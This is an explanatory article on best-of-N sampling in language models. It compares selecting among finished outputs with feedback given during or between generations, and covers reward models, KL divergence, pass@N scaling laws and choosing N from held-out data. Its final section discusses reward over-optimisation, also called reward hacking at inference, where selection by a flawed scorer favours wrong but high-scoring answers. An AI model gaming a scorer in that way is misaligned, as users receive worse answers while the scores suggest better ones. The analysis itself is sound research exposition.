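# Best-of-N sampling compared with feedback during generation in language models

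## Sampling, scoring and the moment at which feedback arrives

Best-of-N sampling is a method for getting better answers from a language model without changing the model. The model generates N complete outputs independently for the same request, a scoring function assigns each one a number, and the system returns the output with the highest score. Other procedures use the extra computation to score an output while it is unfinished, or between one attempt and the next, and the scores change what the model generates. Whether filtering finished outputs works better than guiding unfinished ones depends mostly on what the model is likely to generate in the first place and on how accurate the scores are.

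In the best-known early demonstration of best-of-N, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and trained a second model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For each test problem, their system generated 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier ranked highest. They estimated that this improved performance about as much as making the model thirty times larger. They cite Nichols and colleagues, who had already ranked samples for collaborative storytelling in 2020, and concurrent work on maths problems by Shen and colleagues. In a university lecture, *Advanced Inference Strategies*, Welleck (2025) credits best-of-N to two other papers, one by Stiennon and colleagues (2020) on summarisation and one by Nakano and colleagues on WebGPT, a model that answers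 questions using a web browser.

Best-of-N sampling is a form of inference-time scaling, the umbrella term for spending more computation when a model is in use. Raschka (2026) writes in *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning* that every major provider relies on some form of inference-time scaling. Lambert (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use techniques related to best-of-N, which does not necessarily mean that they run best-of-N itself.

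### The sampling distribution

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Given the request and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats the process until the model produces a token that marks the end. The text written so far is the prefix. Since each draw depends only on the request and the prefix, the probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, a factorisation that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take as their starting point:

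p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Here x is the request and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the output y. If an output has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the model produces that output 18% of the time.

The sampling distribution, also called the base distribution, gives the probability that the model produces each complete output before any selection. It depends on the generation settings, including temperature. A higher temperature spreads probability over more tokens. At temperature zero, the system always takes the most likely token, so a hundred draws would all give the same solution. Cobbe and colleagues used temperature zero when they allowed one solution per problem and 0.7 when they allowed a hundred, because these values worked best in their trials.

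Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, in which they may try an approach, abandon it and start again. These reversals happen within a single draw and no scoring function is applied during it, so they are part of the sampling distribution and do not count as feedback in the sense used here.

### Scoring functions and true quality

A scoring function is anything that assigns a number or a pass/fail verdict to an output. The simplest example is a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run the submitted code and check that it behaves as required. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software projects, uses such tests. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before a human developer's change. According to Epoch AI, the model's solution succeeds if it passes the same tests that validated the developer's change.

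Most requests come without tests, and for these a developer can train a reward model. In the common design that Lambert describes, the developer takes a language model, adds a small output layer that produces a single number, and trains it on pairs of answers to the same request, where a person has preferred one answer to the other. Training fits the numbers to the rule

probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

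where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. A lead of one point then corresponds to a 73% chance of being the preferred answer, and a lead of two points to 88%. Only differences matter: adding ten to every score changes none of these probabilities. That is harmless for best-of-N, which only ever compares answers to the same request.

A language model can also act as the judge, following written instructions on what makes an answer good and returning either a preference between two answers or a grade, often with reasons. Either kind of judgment can be used to choose among many outputs. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, had judges compare every pair among ten candidate answers, a total of 45 comparisons, and selected the answer with the most wins. Another protocol, in which the judge graded each answer separately from 1 to 5, required fewer judgments but produced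 many more ties.

True quality is what the user wants from the output, and a score measures it exactly only in favourable cases. Behavioural tests, for instance, do not measure how well the code is written. Snorkel AI (2026) therefore reports two figures for its coding benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench. The basic solve rate counts solutions that pass behavioural tests, and Claude Opus 5 achieved a rate of 62.1% in a single trial per task. The "tasteful" solve rate also accounts for problems the tests do not measure, such as bloated code or departures from the project's practices.

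A learned score can begin to diverge from actual quality during training. Cobbe and colleagues labelled a training solution as correct whenever it reached the right final answer, and they acknowledge that some solutions get there by flawed reasoning. When the data are human preferences, nobody observes quality directly, and Liu and colleagues describe the reward model as estimating a hidden quantity from noisy comparisons. Hard selection on such a score can increase the difference between score and quality.

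### When the score arrives

The same scoring function can enter the process at different moments, and the moment determines what its score can still change.

With final-only feedback, a system scores only complete outputs and uses the scores only to choose among them. Best-of-N sampling is the standard case. The scores cannot change any output, so if none of the N outputs is good, no scoring function can help. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states this limit for verifiers in general. An advantage is that the outputs do not depend on one another, so a system with enough hardware can generate them all at once.

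Under intermediate feedback, the score of an unfinished output affects whether the system continues it, drops it or rewrites part of it. The system usually generates and scores output in blocks, such as reasoning steps or lines of code. In the version of beam search that Zhou and colleagues tested, for example, the model writes ten candidate first lines, the judge ranks them, and the system keeps the best five. The model then writes two continuations of each, which makes ten candidates again, and the cycle repeats until the remaining answers are complete or reach a length limit. This directs computation towards prefixes that look promising, but it requires a scoring function that can assess unfinished work. None of the judges in that study was designed to do so, and the researchers had to add a note to the instructions explaining that the answer might still be incomplete.

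Feedback between attempts works on whole outputs again, but here the score or comment goes back to the model. Welleck writes the step as

y⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ ~ g(x, y⁽ⁱ⁾, F(y⁽ⁱ⁾))

which means that the model draws the next output given the request x, the previous output y⁽ⁱ⁾ and the feedback F on that output. Zhou and colleagues ran this as one initial answer followed by nine revisions, each in response to a judge's critique, with a final selection among all ten. They point out that reranking and beam search reweigh the model's output distribution, whereas refinement modifies it. The reason lies in the product formula for p(y | x). A critique becomes part of the text on which every later token depends, so the token probabilities themselves change, and an output that was very unlikely under the original request may become a likely one. This requires that the feedback actually reach the model. A system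 that merely tries again after each failure, with the same request, is drawing independent samples and stopping early.

The classification depends on how the system uses a scorer, which the scorer's design does not settle. Lambert lists two uses for process reward models, which are learned scorers of individual reasoning steps: they can score a completed chain of reasoning, or they can guide a search by pruning weak branches. A step-level scorer applied only to finished outputs still gives final-only feedback, because the model has already written every step. For example, the GSM8K verifier produced an estimate after every token, and this version eventually outperformed one that judged only the whole solution, but Cobbe and colleagues used it solely to rank finished solutions. Conversely, a judge that reads only complete answers can provide intermediate feedback. In a "lookahead" variant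 of beam search, Zhou and colleagues had the model quickly complete each partial answer, then used the judge's verdict on the completed text to decide which partial answers to keep.

Working systems often use more than one method. A coding system from Stanford generates ten candidate edits per problem, revising each for up to eight rounds based on what happens when the code runs. Model-written tests then narrow the ten to three, and a further stage picks among those. The revision rounds provide feedback between attempts, while the later stages only filter the candidates.

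### A ten-step example with perfect checkers

Suppose that a solution has ten steps, that the model gets each one right with probability 0.8 regardless of the earlier steps, and that one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong. The last assumption is plausible for 2021 models, because Cobbe and colleagues observed that solutions that veer off course quickly become unrecoverable. A full sample is then right with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107.

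Best-of-8 with a perfect final checker fails only when all eight samples are wrong, which has probability (1 − 0.107)⁸ = 0.403. It therefore succeeds about 60% of the time, and the model writes 80 steps across the eight samples.

If a perfect checker examines each step as soon as it appears and the model gets two tries per step, both tries at a step fail with probability 0.2² = 0.04. All ten steps therefore come out right with probability 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.665. The model writes at most 20 steps, and on average only about ten, because most steps need no second try and a run ends as soon as one step fails twice. Best-of-N would need ten full samples, or 100 steps, to do as well.

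Checking each step saves work because less is discarded when a sample goes wrong. If the error comes at step seven of ten, a step checker rejects only that step. A final checker rejects all ten, including six good steps before the error and three after it that could not have made the solution correct.

Some of the advantage of feedback during generation comes from how the steps are counted. Best-of-8 can draw its samples one at a time and stop at the first success, which lowers its average to about 56 steps. It can also draw all eight in parallel, so that the user waits no longer than for one. Assuming a perfect step checker favours feedback during generation even more, since many tasks have no reliable way to check a single step.

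The example extends to feedback between attempts. Suppose a perfect checker reads the complete solution and reports the position of the first wrong step, and the model keeps everything before that step and rewrites the rest. The model then succeeds within three attempts 56% of the time and within four attempts 75% of the time, writing at most 40 steps. If the checker reported only that the solution was wrong, and the model started afresh each time, it would succeed within four attempts about 37% of the time. Knowing where the first error is therefore roughly doubles the success rate over four attempts.

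### Likelihood ratio and KL divergence

Each of these procedures changes the probability distribution of the outputs that reach the user. An output's likelihood ratio is its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the model's unaided sampling distribution. A ratio of 3 means the output appears three times as often as before.

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, condenses these ratios into one number. It is the average of the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, with each output weighted by its probability under the new distribution, and its unit is the nat. With p for the sampling distribution and q for the new one,

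KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) × ln( q(y) / p(y) )

where the sum runs over all outputs y.

Suppose a model answers a question "yes" with probability 0.2 and "no" with probability 0.8, and a selection procedure changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The likelihood ratios, new probability over old, are 3 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no". The KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is 0.6 × ln 3 + 0.4 × ln 0.5, or about 0.38 nats. A procedure that changes nothing has both ratios at 1 and a divergence of zero. One that always returns "yes" has a ratio of 5 for that answer and a divergence of ln 5, about 1.6 nats. If "yes" had started at 0.01, always returning it would give a divergence of ln 100, about 4.6 nats. Always returning a particular output therefore requires a larger divergence when that output was originally rarer, and no reweighting can produce an output whose original probability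 was zero.

Lambert uses the common term "KL distance" but warns that KL is not a true distance. One reason is that its value depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them in the yes/no example gives 0.33 nats instead of 0.38. He also notes that KL applies to best-of-N, even though best-of-N doesn't change the model, because the selected outputs have their own distribution. In the ten-step example, best-of-8 multiplies the probability of a correct solution by 5.6, and the step checker with two tries multiplies it by 6.2.

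## What best-of-N does to the sampling distribution

In the ten-step example, best-of-8 made a correct solution 5.6 times as likely as in a single sample. No scoring function could have raised that factor above eight. Best-of-N returns one of its N samples, so it can make any output, good or bad, at most N times as likely.

### The best-of-N law

Suppose that no two outputs have the same score, and that each output is so rare that the model almost never writes it twice. Let s(y) be the score of output y and F(s(y)) the share of the model's samples that score below it. Best-of-N returns y when one of the N draws is y and the other N − 1 all score lower. Any of the N draws can be the one that produces y, each does so with probability p(y), and the others all score lower with probability F(s(y)) to the power N − 1. The probability that best-of-N returns y is therefore

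q_N(y) = N × F(s(y))^(N−1) × p(y)

and the likelihood ratio of y is N × F(s(y))^(N−1). With N = 16, an output that beats exactly half of the model's samples becomes about 2,000 times rarer. An output at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, one at the 99th percentile 13.8 times, and the very best 16 times. The break-even point lies at the 83rd percentile, so everything outside the top 17% loses probability.

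The formula depends on an output's rank among the model's samples, not on the size of its score. Taking the logarithm of every score, or making any other change that preserves their order, leaves the result unchanged. Best-of-N therefore only needs a scorer that correctly orders outputs to the same request. The order matters most near the top, because at N = 16 the returned output comes from the best tenth of the distribution 81% of the time.

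Models do repeat themselves on short answers, and then the formula needs a correction. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived a version that allows repeats, assuming only distinct scores and a finite number of possible outputs. The best of N samples scores no higher than y exactly when all N samples score no higher than y. Subtracting the probability that all N score strictly lower leaves

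q_N(y) = (share scoring at or below y)^N − (share scoring below y)^N

In one of their examples, three possible outputs have probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, listed from worst to best. Best-of-4 returns the worst output with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, the middle output with probability 0.9⁴ − 0.3⁴, or 64.8%, and the best output with the remaining probability of 34.4%. The best output becomes 3.4 times as likely, which is below the upper bound of four.

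Best-of-N can multiply an output's probability by at most N. It can return an output y only if it draws y, and the chance that at least one of N draws is y cannot exceed N × p(y), where p(y) is the probability of y in a single draw. This doesn't depend on the scorer, so the limit holds even when scores tie or the scorer is badly wrong. It also holds for the total probability of any group of outputs. If a model writes something harmful once in a million samples, best-of-1000 returns it at most once in a thousand, even when the scorer ranks it above everything else. The same limit applies to an excellent output that starts at one in a million. Selecting block by block can exceed this limit because the factor of N applies again at every block.

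### Win rate and KL divergence

Researchers usually summarise the change with two numbers. The first is the win rate, the probability that the best-of-N output scores higher than one fresh sample from the model. If we draw N + 1 samples and set one aside as the opponent, each of the N + 1 is equally likely to have the highest score. The opponent therefore wins with probability 1/(N + 1) and best-of-N wins with probability N/(N + 1), which is 94% at N = 16.

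This figure contains no information about true quality because the same scoring function is used to select the output and to compare the outputs. If the scores were random numbers, the highest of 16 would still exceed a new random number 94% of the time.

The KL divergence follows from the best-of-N law. Let u be an output's percentile, written as a number between 0 and 1. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is ln N + (N − 1) × ln u, and under best-of-N the average of ln u is −1/N. The divergence from the sampling distribution is therefore

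KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

| N | Largest possible likelihood ratio | Share of samples that become more likely | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 37% | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 16 | 17% | 94% | 1.84 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.5% | 99% | 3.62 |
| 1000 | 1000 | 0.7% | 99.9% | 5.91 |

Going from 16 samples to 1,000 costs more than sixty times as much computation and adds about four nats.

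Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula, which many papers treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. It is exact in the idealised case of the derivation above, where no output has appreciable probability and no scores tie. It is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to draw the same output twice among the N samples. If no output has probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. With N = 16 and δ equal to one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats.

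The formula overestimates the divergence when the best output is already common. If a model has two equally likely outputs, best-of-16 almost always returns the better one, and the true divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. Drawing more samples barely changes the true divergence, but the formula's value keeps growing. Beirami and colleagues observed this with Google's Gemma 9B on prompts such as a question about the capital of France, where the formula was already a loose upper bound at about twenty samples. The win rate formula, N/(N + 1), is also only an upper bound when scores can tie. In the two-output case, the true win rate never exceeds 75%, because half the comparisons are ties, each counted as half a win.

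They also built an artificial case with five outputs, in which the highest-scoring one has probability 0.0001 and the other four share the rest equally. At N = 100, best-of-N nearly always returns the second-best output, and the divergence is about 1.4 nats, while the formula gives 3.6. The top output begins to appear regularly only at around ten thousand samples, and the divergence then climbs towards 9.2 nats. Published comparisons that use the formula are therefore conservative about best-of-N, since they never understate how far it moves the distribution and often overstate it.

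### Coverage of whole outputs

The ceiling of N makes the starting probability of good outputs decisive. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure it with a coverage coefficient. They take a target distribution q, meaning the outputs one would like to obtain, and compute

C = average of q(y)/p(y), with y drawn from q

KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, whereas C averages the ratio itself. A small C means good coverage. Suppose the target consists of all correct outputs, in the same proportions as the model already produces them. If the model produces a correct output with probability p, then every ratio equals 1/p, and so does C.

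The probabilities in this definition are those of complete outputs, so each is a product of the probabilities of all the steps. In the ten-step example, a correct solution has probability 0.107, which gives C = 9.3. With the same 80% reliability per step, a hundred-step solution has C of about five billion, so best-of-N has almost no chance of drawing a correct solution at any practical N.

Coverage also limits what a selection procedure can achieve with an imperfect scorer. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the scores on the model's own samples, and let C be the largest coverage coefficient allowed for the target. Huang and colleagues proved that for every selection procedure there is some problem meeting these conditions on which its expected quality is at least ¼ × √C × ε below the target's. For C = 100 and ε = 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.25 on a quality scale that could run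 from 0 to 1. This is a worst-case result, so the shortfall may be smaller on a particular task, but drawing more samples does not remove the bound.

Best-of-N needs a stricter kind of coverage. To reproduce a target distribution, N must be at least as large as the maximum of q(y)/p(y) over all outputs y, so a low average ratio is not enough. Huang and colleagues found that best-of-N is optimal with a well-chosen N when this maximum is bounded, although quality can fall if N grows too large.

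### How many samples one problem needs

On a task with right and wrong answers, let p be the probability that a single sample is correct. All N samples are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, so

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With a perfect pass/fail scorer, this is also the probability that best-of-N returns a correct output. If p is 1%, sixteen samples include a correct one 14.9% of the time, just under the ceiling of 16%. A hundred samples succeed 63% of the time, and three hundred succeed 95% of the time. For any small p, about 1/p samples give a 63% success rate and about 3/p give 95%. A problem that the model solves once in 100,000 tries therefore needs on the order of 100,000 samples.

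Researchers who want to measure pass@N rarely run N samples over and over. They draw a larger number n once, count the c correct ones, and compute the share of all possible groups of N that contain no correct sample:

estimated pass@N = 1 − (number of ways to choose N from the n − c wrong samples) / (number of ways to choose N from all n)

With ten samples of which two are correct, there are 120 groups of three, and 56 of them contain no correct sample, so the estimate of pass@3 is 53%. The method works only up to N = n, and figures for larger N have to be extrapolated.

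### Why averages over many problems rise slowly

The best-known measurements come from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, who drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on mathematics and programming tasks. They call the share of problems with at least one correct sample "coverage", which corresponds to average pass@N and differs from Huang and colleagues' coefficient. Coverage rose sharply for weak models. On competition mathematics, Pythia-160M, a tiny model by 2024 standards, went from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on programming contests. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the software benchmark SWE-bench, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

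Sampling a cheap model several times could also save money. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. However, none of the Pythia models solved any of the programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code.

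These models are now old, but the shape of the curves still needs an explanation. Brown and colleagues found that on most tasks the average follows roughly

−ln(average pass@N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

with a and b fitted to each model and task. Near the top of the curve, the left-hand side is close to the share of problems still unsolved. If b is 0.3, ten times as many samples only halve that share. This is a power law, and it looks inconsistent with the formula for one problem, where failure shrinks exponentially with N.

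Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, resolved the puzzle by looking at how p varies from problem to problem. For example, if a model solves four problems with probabilities 0.5, 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005 per sample, its average pass@N is 14% for one sample, 36% for ten, 61% for a hundred, 85% for a thousand and 99.8% for ten thousand. For each of the three harder problems, the chance of success rises from about 5% to about 99% over a hundredfold increase in samples. These rises happen one after another, so the average climbs by 22 to 25 points with each tenfold increase up to a thousand samples, and by 15 points with the next.

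On a large benchmark, the problems still unsolved after N samples are mostly those with p below about 1/N. If the share of problems with p below some small value t shrinks in proportion to t^b, the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to N^(−b). For example, when p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, b equals 1 and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(N + 1). Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, such a tail of very hard problems produces the power law and a power law requires such a tail. In Brown and colleagues' data for the Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, they found that the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially and that the values of p had the predicted tail near zero. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that failure falls faster than any power law on benchmarks where hardly any problems have p near zero.

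The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well repeated sampling will work. In the four-problem benchmark, the average p is 0.139. Using that average in the one-problem formula predicts 78% success for ten samples, but the true figure is 36%. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that this method always overestimates success when p differs between problems. They also show that, as the number of samples grows, the success rate of repeated sampling approaches the share of problems with p above zero and cannot exceed it.

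Forecasting the curve from a small number of samples is harder than a simple power law would make it. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual method of fitting a straight line to the measured points on logarithmic axes. The points all come from the same samples, so their errors are related, and the power law may hold only for values of N beyond the measured range. The paper's alternative models the spread of p with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fits it to the number of successes on each problem. It also allocates more samples to the hard problems. Its forecasts were closer than those of older methods to the results of actually drawing 10,000 samples per problem.

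Any such forecast still depends on an assumption about problems the model has almost never solved. Sixteen samples per problem can rarely distinguish a success probability of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, because both nearly always produce sixteen failures. With a thousand samples, the model solves the easier problem 63% of the time and the harder one 1% of the time. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that adding more problems does not in general remove this ambiguity without more samples per problem. When they re-analysed four sets of Brown and colleagues' results as though only 16 samples per problem were available, the average failure rate at a thousand samples was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best case and more than 2,600 in the worst.

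A few very hard problems can dominate such an average. On GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved one problem in only 13 of 10,000 samples and each of the others in more than a fifth of them, so that one problem accounted for nearly all the remaining failure at large N. The programming contests had many more very hard problems, and the same model failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of the 140 tasks.

Newer measurements use fewer samples on harder problems. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) samples 2,048 responses for each of the thirty problems in AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, and cautions that a model with no observed successes on a problem may still be able to solve it, though rarely. After 2,048 failures, a success probability of 0.15% is still plausible. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) samples 1,024 responses per question on earlier AIME papers and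 finds that further training changed which questions a model could solve at all. Those changes came from questions with success probabilities of about one in a thousand, where whether a question counts as solved depends on a few lucky samples.

Pass@1 and pass@N can move in opposite directions. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes this as a common result of training models to reason. Suppose training raises p from 0.5 to 0.9 on an easy problem and lowers it from 0.01 to 0.0001 on a hard one. Across the two problems, average pass@1 rises from about 26% to 45%, while average pass@500 falls from nearly 100% to 52%.

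### Variants that use the scores differently

Rejection sampling to a threshold draws one output at a time and stops at the first whose score reaches a set level. If a share w of the model's samples reaches that level, the procedure needs 1/w draws on average. Each acceptable output becomes 1/w times as likely, and all others are rejected. Beirami and colleagues show that the win rate is 1 − w/2 and the KL divergence from the original distribution is ln(1/w). To match the 94% win rate of best-of-16, the threshold must accept the top 11.8% of samples. That takes 8.5 draws on average, about half as many as best-of-16, but moves the output distribution further from the original, with a divergence of 2.14 nats instead of 1.84.

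The scorer does not have to rank the acceptable outputs, but the threshold must mean the same thing for every request. Unit tests meet this requirement because the threshold is always passing the tests. Reward models trained on comparisons may not, because their scores have no common zero across requests. A fixed threshold could then be easy to reach on one request and unreachable on another, where the system would keep sampling until it reached a limit on draws.

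Soft best-of-N draws N outputs as usual, then picks one at random. The probability of picking output i is proportional to exp(s_i/β), where s_i is its score and β controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. With three samples scoring 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At β = 0.25 the top sample is picked 98% of the time, and as β approaches zero the method becomes ordinary best-of-N. With a very large β, the scores have almost no effect, and the method amounts to taking a single sample. As N grows with β fixed, the returned distribution approaches p(y) × exp(s(y)/β), rescaled to sum to one. Beirami and colleagues give this as the distribution with the highest expected score after subtracting a penalty of β times the KL divergence. So β limits how far the method can move the distribution, even with unlimited samples, and for a finite N the N-fold ceiling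 still applies.

Soft best-of-N needs a scorer that gives meaningful differences between scores as well as the correct order. Doubling every score has no effect on best-of-N but makes soft best-of-N stricter, just as halving β would. A reward model trained on human comparisons has a natural scale. With β = 1, soft best-of-2 picks each answer with exactly the model's predicted probability that a person would prefer it.

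Score-weighted voting suits tasks where many different outputs lead to the same short answer, as in mathematics. It adds up the scores of the samples that give each answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Suppose six of ten samples answer 12 with a score of 0.3 each, three answer 15 with 0.8 each, and one answers 9 with 0.9. Best-of-10 returns 9, an unweighted majority vote returns 12, and weighted voting returns 15, because its total is 2.4, compared with 1.8 for 12 and 0.9 for 9. A single overrated sample therefore affects the result less than in best-of-N.

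Weighted voting depends most on the scores' exact values, because it adds them. If every score in the example rose by one point, the scores' order and differences would stay the same, but the answer 12 would now win by 7.8 to 5.4. Estimated probabilities of correctness work well as weights, but raw reward-model scores need conversion first because they can be negative and have no fixed zero.

As N grows, the winner tends towards the answer with the largest product of frequency and average score. To beat a wrong answer that appears in 60% of samples, a correct answer that appears in 1% needs an average score more than sixty times as high. With unweighted votes, Bay and Yearick point out, more samples only make the wrong answer win more reliably. Brown and colleagues measured the effect with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems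 with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but of the voting and reward-model methods they tried for choosing the final answer, the one that gained most improved in accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

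## What happens when the scoring function is wrong

In the Llama experiment by Brown and colleagues, extra samples barely improved the selected answers. With an imperfect scorer, extra samples beyond some N may even lower true quality, occasionally to below that of a single unselected output. This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking at inference.

### How taking the maximum selects for errors

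Write each score as

score = quality + error

and suppose that the errors average zero over the model's samples. They do not average zero over the outputs that best-of-N returns. Of two equally good outputs, best-of-N returns the one with the more flattering error, and a worse output beats a better one whenever the difference in errors exceeds the difference in quality. With more samples in competition, the winner tends to have a larger error in its favour.

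Extra samples can still improve quality when the scoring function has errors. Suppose the score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of the winning score is then error. As the number of samples grows, the winning score overstates quality by a larger amount, but average quality still rises. Best-of-16 returns an output with an average score of 2.50 and an average quality of 1.25, while best-of-1000 returns one with averages of 4.58 and 2.29.

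What happens at large N depends on how quickly big errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the probability of an error above x shrinks at least exponentially as x grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If quality and error both follow a standard normal distribution, an output with a score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to have a quality of 5 and an error of 5 as a quality of 0 and an error of 10. If the density of large errors instead falls as 1/x³, an error of 10 is only eight times rarer than an error of 5, while a quality of 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than a quality of 0. The second combination is then about 34,000 times as likely as the first, so a score of 10 probably belongs to a mediocre output with a large error. With such heavy-tailed errors, the winning score rises as N grows but comes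 increasingly from error, and the winner's expected quality falls back to that of a random sample.

A simple numerical example shows the same pattern. Suppose a scorer is exact except that it gives one in a thousand outputs, regardless of quality, a higher score than all the others.

| N | Average quality with normal errors | Average quality with the rare fault | Chance of returning a faulty output |
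|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.74 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 | over 99.9% |

The scorer with the rare fault performs better than the other up to about 350 samples and worse after that. Someone who compared the two at N = 16 would therefore choose the wrong scorer for use at N = 1,000.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a similar contrast for reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself towards high scores while a KL penalty keeps it close to the original. With light-tailed errors, weakening the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true quality. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies achieve arbitrarily high scores but are no better than the original model. The reward models they measured were consistent with light-tailed error, though they warn that future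 sources of reward may not be. The theorems cover trained policies, so they do not directly predict how best-of-N behaves at a given N.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had documented over-optimisation before this theory, in their 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for true quality and trained smaller reward models on its judgments. As they selected outputs more strongly by a smaller model's score, the large model's score for those outputs first rose and then fell.

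### Accuracy that falls while the score rises

*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems where true quality is whether the final answer is correct. Three models, Gemma-2-2B-IT, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-4B, each wrote 512 responses to each of the 1,319 test problems. OASST-RM-2.1, a small open reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, scored the responses.

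The average score of the selected response rose with N for all three models, but accuracy did not rise consistently. Compared with a single sample, best-of-256 raised accuracy by 4.23 percentage points for Gemma but lowered it by 0.51 for Llama and 1.50 for Qwen. Smaller values of N did better for Gemma and Llama, which gained 4.84 and 0.33 points when a rule chose N using separate data. For Qwen, no tested N above 1 improved on a single sample.

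The same responses gave a different result with another scorer, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B. Best-of-256 then beat a single sample for all three models, by 23.7 points for Gemma. A safe value of N therefore depends on both the model and the scorer. Huang and colleagues also found that results varied with the scorer when they drew 8,192 samples from Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K. Best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% with a 1.4-billion-parameter OASST scorer and raised it by 13.1% with the 7-billion-parameter ArmoRM.

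A loss like Qwen's requires a scorer that gives its highest scores disproportionately to wrong answers. Random noise cannot cause it. If errors are independent of quality, a better output is at least as likely to get a high score as a worse one, so best-of-N cannot do worse on average than a single sample. Even the heavy-tailed and faulty scorers above only bring quality back to the single-sample level. Qwen's scorer might have favored fluent solutions that contain mistakes, but the accuracy figures do not identify the cause.

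### Choosing N with held-out data

The score keeps rising after true quality peaks, so a developer needs some measurements of true quality to choose N. For problems with known answers, the developer can easily store many responses to a separate set of problems, simulate best-of-N for each candidate N, and keep the one with the highest accuracy.

Schweisthal and colleagues address the harder case in which only one response per request has a quality label, perhaps because a user rated it. They weight each label by the response's likelihood ratio under best-of-N, which the best-of-N law gives from the response's percentile among the model's samples. They estimate that percentile by scoring more samples, which need no labels. Their method also predicts the quality of unlabelled responses and uses the labels to correct the predictions. For large datasets, the estimate stays valid even if the predictor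 is wrong.

Large values of N are hard to evaluate this way. The weighted labels from 3,973 problems carry about as much information as 25 equally weighted labels at N = 256, and about ten at N = 512, because few of the labelled responses rank near the top for their problem.

The simplest rule picks the N with the highest estimated accuracy. A more cautious rule computes, for each N, a lower confidence bound on the gain over a single sample. It picks the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is positive. With enough data, this rule guarantees, with at least the chosen level of confidence (95% in these experiments), that the chosen N is no worse than a single sample.

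The Qwen model with the OASST scorer is a hard test because the best choice is N = 1. Over 100 repetitions, choosing the N with the highest estimate lost 0.82 points on average and did harm 73% of the time. The cautious rule lost 0.19 points and did harm 14% of the time. That rate is still well above the nominal 5%, and Schweisthal and colleagues point to overly narrow confidence intervals at the largest N as a cause. The cautious rule also gives up some improvement when the scorer is good. With Gemma and the Skywork scorer, it gained 20.6 points, while using 256 samples every time gained 23.7.

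The guarantee applies to the average over requests that resemble the held-out ones, so a single N can be too large for some of those requests and too small for others.

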